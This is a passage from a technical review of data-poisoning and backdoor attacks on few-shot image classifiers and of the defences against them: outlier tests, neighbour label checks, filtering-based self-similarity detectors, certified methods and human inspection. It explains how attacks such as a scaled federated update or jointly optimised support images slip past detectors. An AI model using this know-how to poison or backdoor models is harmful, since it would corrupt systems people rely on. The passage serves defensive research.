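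Feature vectors with hundreds of numbers make the problem worse. Suppose the encoder outputs 384 numbers per image. After the defender subtracts the mean, five such vectors can vary in at most four independent directions, so their covariance matrix has rank at most four and the estimated variance is zero in at least 380 directions. Whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction, so it is impossible in those 380 or more. Pooling all 25 images after subtracting each class's mean gives at most 20 usable directions.

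If the defender whitens only the four directions in which the five images of one class vary, all five end up the same distance from the mean, about 1.79 standard deviations. An image with very unusual features therefore gets the same score as the rest. This holds for any five images unless their features vary in fewer than four directions. Similarly, any triangle on a flat sheet can be stretched into an equilateral one, whose corners are all equally far from the centre.

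SPECTRE avoids some of this by compressing the features, but its guarantee still requires far more than five examples. With a fifth of the class poisoned, the $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ term in the required number of examples is 400 for four dimensions and 25 for one, before constants and logarithmic factors.

Five images per class are too few for activation clustering to give informative group sizes. K-means can split them only 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, so even a clean class cannot divide equally. A 4 to 1 split could mean that one image is poisoned or that one photograph has an unusual background. Spectral Signatures is similarly ambiguous, because the most unusual of the five images largely determines the direction of greatest variation. It also deletes one and a half times as many images as the defender assumes are poisoned. If the defender allows for one poisoned image per class, that means deleting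 one or two images from every class, or between 5 and 10 of the 25.

A defender might instead calibrate the test with clean images. The usual method is to score a suspect image, count how many of $n$ clean reference images have scores at least as extreme, add one, and divide by $n+1$. This p-value is small when the suspect is more extreme than nearly all the clean images. With five clean references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 17%, so the test cannot reach the customary 5% level. The 5% level requires at least 19 clean images and the 1% level at least 99, but a defender with 19 verified photographs of a species could use them as the support set instead of testing suspect ones.

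False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean classes and its errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 22.6% of clean five-class tasks:

$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.226$$

If a defender tests each image at a 5% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, it flags at least one image in 72.3% of clean 25-image sets. Keeping the rate for the whole set at 5% would require a rate of about 0.2% per image, and calibrating a rank test that strictly would take nearly 500 clean images. Errors may well be correlated, for example because one photographer took all the pictures of a species. Fewer clean sets would then raise an alarm, but each alarm would tend to involve more images. Each image the defender deletes by mistake removes a fifth of its class's examples.

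### Checking labels against neighbours

The small number of images per class affects label checks less, because they compare each image with the whole support set. Suppose the birdwatcher's 25 photographs cover five species, with five photographs labelled "stork" and five labelled "heron". One of the "stork" photographs shows a heron, and the other 24 labels are correct. The birdwatcher applies deep k-NN with $k=3$, using an encoder that separates the species well.

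The three nearest neighbours of the mislabelled image are all herons labelled "heron", which doesn't match its own label, so the check flags it. Each of the four genuine storks has the other three as its nearest neighbours, and all of them share its label, so it passes. A genuine heron may have the mislabelled image among its three nearest neighbours, but the other two will be labelled "heron", so it also passes, and the check removes only the mislabelled image.

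The choice of $k$ matters much more than it would in a large dataset, because each image has only four others from its own class. With $k=24$, every image in a clean set would have four neighbours that share its label and five from each of the other classes, so the check would flag all 25. If the four classmates are the nearest neighbours, a clean image is certain to pass only when $k$ is eight or less. Peri and colleagues advise setting $k$ above twice the number of poisoned images, which then allows for at most three poisoned images. Even three wrong labels would be a problem if they were all in one class. If three of the "storks" were herons, each of the two genuine storks would have just one true classmate, and the check might well flag the genuine storks too.

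A label check also works less well when the classes look similar to the encoder. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) counted the CIFAR-10 images that an attacker could relabel without a neighbour check noticing. None of the 5,000 trucks could pass as a deer, but 265 of the 5,000 dogs could pass as cats. Few-shot users often want to distinguish closely related species, so a neighbour check may miss some of their mislabelled images, as it does with dogs and cats.

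The check misses altered images with correct labels unless their features have moved in among those of another class, as the frogs' did. FLBA does not need to move features that far. In the earlier ProtoNet example, the attack leaves the distances within each class unchanged and increases the distance between the two prototypes from 4 to about 4.5, so the labels of an altered image's neighbours match its own at least as strongly as before. FLBA's penalty on large changes in the features would also tend to keep each image near its own class.

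### What recent tests on full datasets found

Dey and Islam tested all four kinds of detector, or close variants of them, on a recent attack called FLIP, which changes labels but not images. On CIFAR-10, changing 3% of the labels gave an ASR of 99.7%. They kept the score fixed and changed the features to find out whether detectors failed because of the score or because of the features used to compute it.

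The scores here are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned example above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On an attack that mainly relabelled dogs as cats, a neighbour check scored 0.546 using features from a model trained on the poisoned labels. The same check scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public encoder that was not trained on those labels. It scored 0.995 with features from a model trained on correct labels, which suggests that ordinary classifier features are good enough for this check unless training has fitted them to the wrong labels.

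This is encouraging for few-shot learning, because Baseline++ and ProtoNet use an encoder that the support labels never alter. However, freezing the encoder does not help detectors that ignore labels when they score images within a class. In the dog–cat attack, the AUROC of activation clustering within the target class fell from 0.903 on the poisoned model's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's, far worse than chance. Training on poisoned data teaches a model to separate poisoned examples from clean ones, which creates the groups that activation clustering relies on. A frozen encoder has not learned this separation. Methods like activation clustering and Spectral Signatures may therefore be poorly suited to few-shot models even if they had enough examples.

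The detectors also differ greatly in how many clean images they delete. Dey and Islam compared how many clean images each one deletes when catching 90% of the 1,500 poisoned examples among 50,000. Their own method compares each image with the class prototypes using DINOv2 features, while the other three use features from the poisoned model.

| Detector | Clean images deleted, truck–deer attack | Clean images deleted, dog–cat attack |
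|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 11,145 | never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never caught 90% |
| Prototype check | 69 | 2,082 |

In this comparison, the defender does not know which class the attacker targeted. When Dey and Islam gave SPECTRE the target class in the dog–cat attack, it flagged 83% of the poisoned images but also 1,739 clean ones, which is roughly as good as the prototype check.

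A higher AUROC did not guarantee a safer model. In the dog–cat attack, Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the prototype check's 0.951. But after Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each method and retrained, the ASR was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the prototype check. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked images are deleted.

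None of these figures applies to a five-shot task. One mislabelled image among 5,000 hardly moves its class prototype, but one among five moves it noticeably, and Peri and colleagues had already warned that the mean of a small class is easy to poison. Dey and Islam also tested only one dataset, whose images resemble DINOv2's training images. They note that the check may fail on subjects such as medical scans, because the encoder may not place similar images together. Few-shot learning often involves such unfamiliar subjects. The most important difference is that FLIP uses wrong labels on unaltered images, whereas FLBA alters the images and keeps their labels correct.

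Broader reviews report mixed results even for large datasets. Abbasi and colleagues describe filters based on spectra and activations as effective against many attacks that use wrong labels or visible patches. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that few tested clean-label attacks. They also ran 15 defences. With Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was 41% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. They used each defence's default settings, so tuning might have lowered these rates.

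### When the altered images are not a minority

Abad and colleagues' results may be partly due to poisoned images outnumbering genuine ones in the target class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the images an attacker relabels from other classes all join the target class. A poisoning rate of 0.5% adds 250 images, about a third of the resulting class. At 1% the poisoned images make up half the class, and at 5% they outnumber the genuine images five to one, which violates the basic assumption of Spectral Signatures. This cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks also tend to become stronger with more poison.

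If three of the five images in a class are altered and resemble one another, the two clean images become the minority, and an outlier test that works as designed will flag them. Deleting them would leave only poisoned images in the class.

When all five examples are altered, a test that only compares them with one another may be unable to detect the change. Applying the same shift to every example, as in the earlier example of species A, preserves distances, cluster sizes and directions of variation. The test then flags altered classes exactly as often as clean ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. More examples, even 5,000, would not help if they were all shifted the same way.

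FLBA computes a separate perturbation for each image, so it probably does not shift them all by exactly the same amount. Differences among the shifts could leave a trace, though its size is unknown.

Altered images can also escape detection when they are a minority. In most class pairs, Spectral Signatures flagged 135 images but missed all of Saha and colleagues' altered ones, while flagging 135 at random would have caught about 15 of them. The altered images must have lain closer to the class mean than many clean ones along the direction the test examined. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of separation between altered and clean images.

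To detect a shift that all the images share, a defender needs some expectation of what unaltered images look like. That expectation can come from trusted reference images, or from a property of ordinary photographs that the perturbations disturb, such as how a photograph's features change under mild filtering.

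## Can a support set be tested against itself?

Filtering can reveal a shift that all five images of a class share, because small perturbations are often fragile. Mild smoothing can remove much of a perturbation and so change the image's features considerably, while the features of an ordinary photograph change much less. A defender can therefore filter some of the suspect images and check whether the unfiltered ones still match them, without any trusted photographs of the class.

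Tan and colleagues built their 2020 detector on this idea, which they call self-similarity and filtering. A year later, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* extended the tests to a third classifier, more filters and weaker attacks. Both papers test the method on attacks that make one class unrecognisable, not on backdoors.

### Holding out one image

Suppose the birdwatcher wants to check five photographs labelled "heron". The defender sets one of them aside and treats it as a query. The other four serve as the heron support set, and the model gives the held-out image a score, or logit, for every class in the task. The defender then passes the four support images through a filter, leaves the held-out image as it is, and asks the model to score it again. The detector's score is the L1 distance between the two lists of logits, which is the sum of the absolute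 changes:

$$U=\sum_j \big|\,h_j(r(S'),x)-h_j(S',x)\,\big|$$

Here $x$ is the held-out image, $S'$ contains the other four, $r$ is the filter, and $h_j$ is the logit for class $j$. If $U$ exceeds a threshold, the defender flags the whole class, but the score doesn't identify which of the five images the attacker altered. To set the threshold, Tan and colleagues suggest running the test on clean support sets and choosing a value that only, say, 5% of them exceed.

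This example uses invented logits for a ProtoNet, whose logit for a class is minus the squared distance from the image to the class's prototype, so a logit nearer zero means a better match. With clean photographs, the held-out heron has a heron logit of −3.0, and its next-best logit is −12.0, for stork. After the defender filters the other four herons, their prototype moves slightly and the heron logit becomes −3.4. The other species' logits stay the same because the defender has not filtered their photographs, so the score is 0.4.

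With poisoned photographs, the heron logit starts at −1.0, a better match than with clean ones, even though the attacker has moved all five images away from genuine herons. Filtering removes the shift from four of them, but the held-out image keeps it, and the heron logit falls to −9.0. The score is 8.0. If 95% of clean classes score below 1.0, the defender uses 1.0 as the threshold and flags the class. The model would classify the held-out image as a heron both before and after filtering, because −9.0 is still higher than −12.0, so a defender who compared only the predicted labels would miss the attack.

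### How filtering exposes a shared shift

The same arithmetic shows why this test can succeed where outlier tests fail. Let $q$ be the held-out image's features without the attack, $p$ the mean of the other four images' features without the attack, and $u$ the shift that the attacker adds to all five. Before filtering, the held-out image is at $q+u$ and the prototype is at $p+u$. The shift cancels, so the squared distance between them is $\|q-p\|^2$, the same as for clean images.

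If the filter removes a share $\rho$ of the shift from the four support images, the prototype moves to $p+(1-\rho)u$. The shift no longer cancels, and the score is

$$U=\big|\,2\rho\,u\cdot(q-p)+\rho^2\|u\|^2\,\big|$$

In the hypothetical example, $q-p$ is one unit long and the filter removes a two-unit shift in the same direction, which gives 2 × 2 + 4 = 8.

The term $2\rho\,u\cdot(q-p)$ depends on which image the defender holds out, and it can be negative. If the quantity inside the bars is positive for all five choices, averaging over them cancels the term, because the five differences $q-p$ add up to zero. Tan and colleagues mention averaging as an option but found that a single random choice already worked well.

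Real filters also move the features of clean images a little, so the attacker's shift must be large enough to stand out if it is to be detected. Halving the shift reduces the term $\rho^2\|u\|^2$ to a quarter. The detector therefore seems best suited to attacks that move features a long way. An attack that must ruin a whole class probably does this.

### The attacks and the classifiers

The experiments used 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The three classifiers were ProtoNet, RelationNet and the Cross-Attention Network (CAN), all of which compare queries with support images. RelationNet uses a small trained network to judge how well two images' features match, and CAN gives more weight to the parts of two images that are relevant to each other. Their clean accuracy was between 66% and 79% on miniImageNet and between 72% and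 89% on CUB.

The attacker knows the model's weights and replaces all five support images of one class. The main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a slightly noisy copy of the original images and repeats one small step:

$$x_{i}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_{i-1}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big\}$$

Each step changes every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss $L$, and clipping then keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The extended paper used bounds of 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255. FLBA's bound of 8/255 falls between the two larger ones, though perturbations with the same bound can shift features very differently.

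At every step, the attacker also draws new classes to accompany the target class, with new support images and new queries, so the finished images spoil recognition of herons whatever other species are in the task. In the tests, one set of altered images usually worked again in new tasks, so an attacker could prepare the images once and leave them online for people to download. Adding the stored perturbations to other photographs of the same class worked less often, and how often it worked varied from class to class.

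They also used a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that still causes a misclassification by a chosen margin. They replaced its usual optimiser with plain gradient descent because the original did not produce effective images. This variant does not limit the change to any one pixel, so the perturbations may have been visible.

For each attack, the experimenters made 50 poisoned support sets for each of 10 miniImageNet classes and 25 CUB classes, for totals of 500 and 1,250. Because these sets come from only 35 classes, the results are better evidence about variation among perturbations than among classes.

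### Altered images match one another too well

The table shows how often each model assigned a held-out image to its own class, using the remaining four images as support. Before any filtering, the models did this more often with sets of altered images than with sets of genuine ones.

| Classifier | Dataset | Clean (%) | PGD at 12/255 (%) | Carlini–Wagner variant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | miniImageNet | 69.7 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
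| RelationNet | CUB | 83.4 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
| CAN | miniImageNet | 78.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CAN | CUB | 87.6 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| ProtoNet | miniImageNet | 67.9 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| ProtoNet | CUB | 84.3 | 99.8 | 98.1 |

A user who checks whether the images in a support set are similar to one another will therefore find the poisoned class more convincing than a clean one. This is probably because the attack pushes all five images towards the same region of feature space, away from the genuine images of the class.

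A test without a filter could flag any class whose five images are all classified correctly using the rest of the support set, but it would also flag many clean classes. On ProtoNet, it would flag nearly every poisoned class from miniImageNet. If errors on clean images are independent, it would also flag about 14% of clean classes (0.679⁵ ≈ 0.14), and about 52% for CAN on CUB. The rule becomes less useful as encoders improve, because more clean classes get a perfect result.

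The table also shows that detection does not require strong agreement. With RelationNet on miniImageNet, PGD raised the recognition rate only from 69.7% to 73.6%, but the best version of the filtered test still separated poisoned sets from clean ones almost perfectly. The detector depends mainly on how the altered images respond to filtering.

### Choosing a filter

A useful filter must remove perturbations while barely changing the features of ordinary photographs. The extended paper compared five.

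The most elaborate filter is a feature-preserving autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it from the compressed version, which tends to discard details the network has not learned to reproduce. Tan and colleagues first trained one to reproduce pixels, and it detected attacks poorly. A reconstruction can look right but lack fine details that the classifier's encoder uses. If filtering also changes the features of clean images, both clean and poisoned sets get high scores.

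They therefore trained the autoencoder further with a loss that also compares the features of each image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$0.01\,\frac{\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(x)}}+\frac{\|f(x)-f(\hat x)\|_2^2}{\sqrt{\dim(f)}}$$

The function $f$ is the few-shot model's encoder, and $\dim$ is the number of values in an image or a feature vector. The autoencoder was trained on clean images from the classes used to train the few-shot model, so it learned to preserve the features of ordinary photographs but was not trained to preserve those of perturbed ones. It needed no attacked images or labels, and it still worked on classes it had never seen. A defender who switches encoders would presumably have to train a new autoencoder.

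The other filters need no training on photographs. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood, which smooths away isolated changes. Total variation minimisation picks pixels at random and reconstructs the image so that it stays close to the original but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. Bit reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. The simplest filter adds random noise to try to mask the perturbation.

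The table gives the AUROC on miniImageNet for PGD at 12/255 (before the slash) and the stronger setting of the Carlini–Wagner variant (after the slash).

| Filter | RelationNet | CAN | ProtoNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-preserving autoencoder | 0.999 / 0.979 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.973 |
| Median filter | 0.998 / 0.936 | 0.995 / 0.963 | 0.998 / 0.945 |
| Total variation minimisation | 0.813 / 0.520 | 0.938 / 0.983 | 0.999 / 0.960 |
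| Bit reduction | 0.415 / 0.297 | 0.938 / 0.999 | 0.357 / 0.422 |
| Random noise | 0.765 / 0.455 | 0.657 / 0.007 | 0.998 / 0.902 |

Across both datasets, the autoencoder's AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999 on PGD and 0.942 to 0.999 on the Carlini–Wagner variant. It also performed well on the weaker versions of both attacks. The median filter takes almost no effort to apply and did nearly as well. Its lowest AUROC at these attack strengths was 0.899, for RelationNet on CUB, so it is a reasonable option for a defender who can't train an autoencoder.

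Tan and colleagues added a third term to the autoencoder's loss to preserve the classifier's logits as well as its features, but this did not help. On RelationNet, the results for PGD were unchanged and those for the Carlini–Wagner variant fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.950 on miniImageNet.

### How many attacks would a defender catch?

Neither paper reports detection rates at a fixed threshold, but AUROC gives a rough estimate if the scores of clean and poisoned classes are normally distributed with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.999 then corresponds to catching more than 99% of poisoned classes with a 5% false-alarm rate. The autoencoder's lowest AUROC, 0.942, corresponds to catching about 72% at the same false-alarm rate.

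But a 5% false-alarm rate for a whole five-class task allows only about 1% per class. Under the same assumptions, the detection rate falls to about 46% for an AUROC of 0.942 but is still about 98% for 0.999.

The threshold is easier to calibrate than in the outlier tests because the clean support sets need not contain herons. A defender can assemble thousands of them from the public classes used to train the encoder. But the encoder may well respond differently to filtered images from unfamiliar classes, so a threshold set on familiar ones could produce too many false alarms or too few detections on new ones. AUROC does not measure this risk, since it does not depend on a particular threshold.

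### Where the test breaks down

Replacing logits with predicted labels makes the detector much less reliable. In this version, the defender holds out each of the five images in turn, filters the other four, and counts how many of the held-out images the model misclassifies. With the autoencoder and PGD, the AUROC was at least 0.991 for CAN on both datasets, but only 0.451 and 0.326 for RelationNet. As in the invented example, the logits can change a lot without changing the label. Clean sets also produce errors, because the model sometimes misclassifies a genuine heron.

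With the median filter and ProtoNet, the label-based version had an AUROC of 0.000 on PGD for both datasets. Clean sets almost always scored higher than poisoned ones, presumably because ProtoNet still classified a held-out poisoned image from the filtered poisoned images more reliably than it classified a clean image from other clean images. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have separated the two kinds of set almost perfectly.

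*Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach* concludes that logits are more informative than labels. In its results, this is true for the autoencoder and the median filter, but with total variation minimisation, labels gave a higher AUROC than logits in all four tests on RelationNet, for example 0.764 against 0.520 for the Carlini–Wagner variant on miniImageNet.

Bit reduction was even less consistent. Flagging low scores instead of high ones worked better, so the experimenters reversed the rule for all three models. Tan and colleagues had argued in their first paper that reversing a threshold would be inconsistent, and had treated the need for it as a sign that a filter is unreliable. Bit reduction's AUROC was between 0.938 and 0.999 on CAN, but between 0.057 and 0.518 on the other two classifiers. Reversal turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so the filter does badly on at least one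 model in either direction.

The size of the rounding steps may explain part of this. The tests reduced each colour channel to six bits, or 64 levels spaced about 4/255 apart. A perturbation of 12/255 spans three steps and mostly survives, so the altered images still match one another after filtering. Their logits may therefore change less than those of clean images.

These reversals are a practical problem because clean images are enough to set a threshold but don't show whether attacks raise or lower the score. A defender could avoid having to choose by flagging both unusually high and unusually low scores, but this would require a stricter threshold on each side. Neither paper tests this approach.

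The extended paper also tried two general methods for finding unusual inputs. ODIN slightly changes an input to raise the model's confidence and flags the input if confidence remains low. An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the data at random values and flags points that become separated from the rest after few cuts. Both performed well in some settings and failed in others. ODIN may fail because altered images match one another well, so the model is not necessarily unsure about them. The isolation forest sometimes failed even though the experimenters chose its number of trees using a mixture of clean and attacked data, which few real defenders would have.

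The method also cannot run on 1-shot tasks. With two images per class, it would compare one filtered image with one unfiltered image, and the score would depend heavily on how similar those two images happened to be. All the published results use five images per class.

They are also limited to classifiers that do not train on the support set. In principle, a defender could apply the same test to Baseline++ or MAML by adapting the model twice, once with the filtered images and once without. Every logit could then change, because training on one class affects the scores of the others. Any randomness in the training would also add noise to the comparison. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works.

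### One altered image in five

The extended paper tested attacks that altered only one of the five images, on CAN with the autoencoder. It reports that the AUROC fell, but that the detector still caught these attacks to "a reasonable extent".

Part of the problem is that the defender chooses the held-out image at random. One time in five, the defender holds out the altered image and filters four clean ones, so the filter is never applied to the perturbation. The other four times, the altered image is one of four that determine the prototype. In a ProtoNet, it then moves the prototype by only a quarter of its own shift. A filter that removes the shift completely therefore leaves a squared term one sixteenth as large as when all five images share the shift. The paper suggests averaging the score over several choices of held-out image, which would reduce the effect of chance but would not restore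 the lost signal.

The paper also argues that this weakness matters less because a single altered image does less damage. In its tests, the attack was much less successful with one altered image than with five. This is good evidence about one altered image in one class, but it doesn't show that altering a small share of a support set is generally harmless.

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021), in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, found that even a small set of malicious images could significantly reduce accuracy. Their attack optimises the altered images together. It runs the model's whole adaptation process on the support set, measures the loss on queries, and backpropagates to find how to change each altered pixel to increase that loss. The images can therefore complement one another, whereas images designed separately might duplicate or counteract each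 other's effects.

*Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, has the fullest results. They attacked Simple CNAPS, a model that resembles ProtoNet but also uses the support set to adjust its encoder, and altered 20% of the images in every class. They could change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, or about 13/255, which is close to Tan and colleagues' strongest PGD setting. Accuracy on new queries fell from 78.5% to 7.2% for pictures of aircraft and from 71.4% to 8.9% for birds.

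Joint optimisation accounted for most of this damage. Oldewage and colleagues also made adversarial images in the ordinary way, designing each to fool a model that had already adapted. Putting these images into the support set reduced accuracy only to 65.3% on aircraft and 50.6% on birds. The joint attack did less damage on simpler pictures, lowering accuracy on handwritten digits from 90.3% to 68.9%.

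A direct comparison between these experiments and the single-image test would be unfair. In the single-image test, one altered heron photograph makes up 4% of a 25-image support set, and the other four species are clean. Oldewage and colleagues altered a fifth of every class in support sets of up to 500 images, so the attacker could coordinate up to 100 images. In their model, poisoned images also affect the encoder as well as the prototypes, which gives the attacker another way to do harm. The results therefore don't contradict the claim about one image in five, but they undermine the broader claim that attacks too sparse to detect are also too weak to matter.

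The attacker needs to know the model. In a test on CIFAR-100 with larger perturbations and half of the support set altered, the joint attack reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model it was designed for. On a model with a different encoder, the same images reduced accuracy from 40.1% to 28.9%, about the same as the simpler attack's 29.9%. With a fifth of the set altered, a version designed to transfer better reduced accuracy on the other encoder by less than four percentage points. Oldewage and colleagues tried several ways to improve transfer, but none made the joint attack significantly better than the simpler one.

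Neither group tested the filtered self-similarity detector on jointly optimised images. They would probably be harder to detect than a class whose images all share one shift, because the attacker can leave most images in each class clean and does not have to move the altered ones in the same direction.

### What has followed

Five years after the extended paper, no one else appears to have replicated its results. Later work on poisoned support sets has mostly focused on making models tolerate altered images. Oldewage and colleagues proposed a form of adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks as it learns, and reported that it made the model more robust to altered support images and altered queries.

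More recent methods offer a mathematical guarantee that an individual prediction will hold if no more than a certain number of support images are altered. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) measures the distance from a query to every support image, discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances in each class, and averages the rest. If a class has five images and two distances are discarded at each end, only the middle one remains. An attacker who alters two of the five images, however drastically, can't push this middle distance outside the range of the three clean ones. *FCert* uses such limits to calculate how many altered images each prediction can withstand.

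*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) strengthened this approach for models such as CLIP by also comparing the query with the written name of each class. Certified accuracy is the share of queries for which the model's answer is both correct and guaranteed. On tieredImageNet with ten images per class, certified accuracy with three altered images was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. With five altered images, it was zero for both methods because the attacker could control half of one class.

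Another version assumes that each perturbation is small, so some guarantees hold even when most of a class is altered. It adds random noise to the support images, then cleans them with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Its certified accuracy on tieredImageNet was 62% with five altered images and 28% with nine. These percentages come from only ten tasks with five queries each, so they are imprecise. The calculation took about an hour, compared with roughly five seconds for FCert.

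A certified classifier does not flag poisoned photographs, so a user may never learn that someone supplied them. Lai and colleagues list adversarial training and the distillation of robust parameters as the existing defences without guarantees for few-shot models, but they list no detectors. Self-similarity works best when the attacker has altered all five images of a class, while trimming distances can tolerate at most two altered images. For three or four, trimming offers no guarantee, and the extended paper predicts that its detector would perform between its results for one and for five but reports no test.

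## What must the defender already trust?

To find anomalies, a defender has to compare the suspect images with something the attacker has not also tampered with. Filtering tests rely on a clean encoder, neighbour checks on mostly correct labels, and outlier tests on a mostly clean class. Other defences need a verified set, a separate group of images that the defender has independently confirmed as clean or poisoned. Attackers can undermine all of these, and a few-shot user can check some of them much more easily than others.

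### A poisoned encoder can survive adaptation

Few-shot users rarely train their own encoder, so they may download a poisoned one. Chen, Babakniya and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-learning*, found that the backdoor mostly survived adaptation to a clean support set.

In the main experiments, four users jointly trained a model that each of them could later adapt to new classes. In every round, three users trained on their own images and sent their weight changes to a central server, which combined them. The training used Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile repeatedly adapts the weights to small random tasks, then moves the shared starting weights part of the way towards the adapted ones.

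One of the four was an attacker, who took part in a single round. The attacker trained a poisoned model with weights $\theta_a$, starting from the shared weights $\theta_G$, and exaggerated the difference before sending it:

$$u=\lambda(\theta_a-\theta_G),\qquad \lambda=3$$

If the server averages three updates equally, the factor of three cancels the averaging, so the shared model receives the attacker's full change.

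The attacker used wrong labels and visible triggers. On miniImageNet, the attacker added a pattern to pictures of yawls, a kind of sailing boat, and labelled them as arctic foxes. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which each class is one person, the trigger was a black cowboy hat, and the attacker gave pictures of one man wearing it another person's label. The third dataset, Omniglot, contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

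The honest users then tried to remove the backdoor. They either continued the joint training on clean images for 50 to 100 rounds, or fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean 5-way 5-shot tasks for 500 steps, ten times the usual number. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered images that the attacker had not used in training.

| Dataset | Just after the attack (%) | After more joint training (%) | After long fine-tuning (%) |
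|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 77 | 50 | over 80 |
| miniImageNet | 55 | 48 | about 50 |
| CelebA | 90 | 67 | 92 |

Clean support images never contain the trigger, so adapting to them probably does little to change the model's response to it. Fine-tuning helped more when the users' tasks also included correctly labelled images from the class that the attacker had mislabelled, although a real user would not know which class to include. With these images, ASR fell to about 10% on Omniglot but by only about ten points on CelebA.

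The backdoor works only if the user's task includes the target class, as every test task did. For example, an attacker who targets arctic foxes cannot use it against a birdwatcher whose five classes are all birds.

A poisoned encoder might also defeat detectors that inspect the support set. An attacker who controls the encoder's training could, in principle, make it give altered images ordinary features, so tests based on those features would miss them. Nobody appears to have tried this against a support-set detector.

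### Relying on the support set instead

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that each user can run alone. It discards much of what the shared model has learned and classifies each query by comparing it with the support examples, as in a matching network, an older few-shot method.

The user begins by mixing the shared weights $\theta$ with freshly drawn random weights $\theta_g$:

$$\theta'=\delta\theta+(1-\delta)\theta_g$$

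In the main tests $\delta$ was 0.3, so the random weights counted for more than the shared ones. The user then removes the model's final classification layer and keeps only the part that computes features. For a query $x$, the prediction is a weighted average of the support labels $y_k$:

$$\hat y=\sum_k a(x,x_k)\,y_k,\qquad a(x,x_k)=\frac{e^{\beta\, c(\alpha\odot f(x),\,f(x_k))}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, c(\alpha\odot f(x),\,f(x_j))}}$$

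Here $c$ is the cosine similarity, and $\alpha$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, which lets the user reduce that feature's influence. $\beta$ controls how strongly the vote favours the most similar examples. The user trains $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the support set for a few steps, then trains them together with the rest of the weights. The attacker cannot set $\alpha$ or $\beta$ through the shared model. Chen and colleagues expect the training to suppress features that only the trigger activates.

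The attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 20%, the level of random guessing, on Omniglot and miniImageNet. On CelebA it fell to about 50% in the experiments, although the paper's introduction gives 40%. The defence also reduced accuracy on new classes in miniImageNet from about 50% to 35%, which is not far above guessing.

The random weights appear to account for much of the defence's effect. With $\delta=0.6$, which keeps more of the shared model, the backdoor survived on Omniglot and CelebA, and ASR on CelebA was about 90%. Chen and colleagues also tried the random weights without the voting. On miniImageNet, ASR was 30%, compared with 20% for the full defence. On CelebA, ASR was between 20% and 30%, lower than with the full defence, but accuracy fell from 70% or more to about 60%. The defence thus removes the backdoor partly by removing useful knowledge, which would be especially wasteful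 with a large encoder such as CLIP.

A server that can see every user's update can use a simpler defense. It takes the median of the proposed changes to each weight instead of their sum, which discards the attacker's exaggerated values. This stopped the attack with little loss of accuracy, but a server with this access might also reconstruct users' private images from their updates. The attack was also easy to stop this way because its update was so large.

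With the matching-network defence, the user depends less on the encoder but more on the support set. If an attacker has altered the support images, the user trains $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the other weights on those images, then classifies every query using the same images. The defence therefore offers no protection against FLBA.

### What professional inspectors can see

Users can check labels by looking at the images. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how well people do this, using 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector examined 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned, and marked the ones that looked wrong. The study covered 16 attacks, with three inspectors for each.

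The inspectors found about 92% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, 89% when it changed both labels and images, and under 14% when it altered images but left the labels correct. Someone who flagged one image in ten at random would find 10%. Five of the 16 attacks left the labels correct, so the 14% figure comes from 15 inspectors. Across the whole study, the inspectors also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

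These rates suggest that inspection helps few-shot users catch wrong labels. Suppose an attacker mislabels one image in each class of a 5-way 5-shot task. If the inspector's errors are independent, the inspector has about a 65% chance of catching all five, but will also discard about two of the 20 genuine images.

Inspection is of little use against FLBA. At the rates in the study, an inspector would flag three or four of FLBA's 25 altered images and two or three images in a clean set, which is too small a difference to tell the sets apart reliably.

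CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, while few-shot users usually have larger photographs. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution to later work. Larger images might make perturbations easier to notice, but they also give the attacker more pixels to spread a small change across.

### A verified set with one bad image

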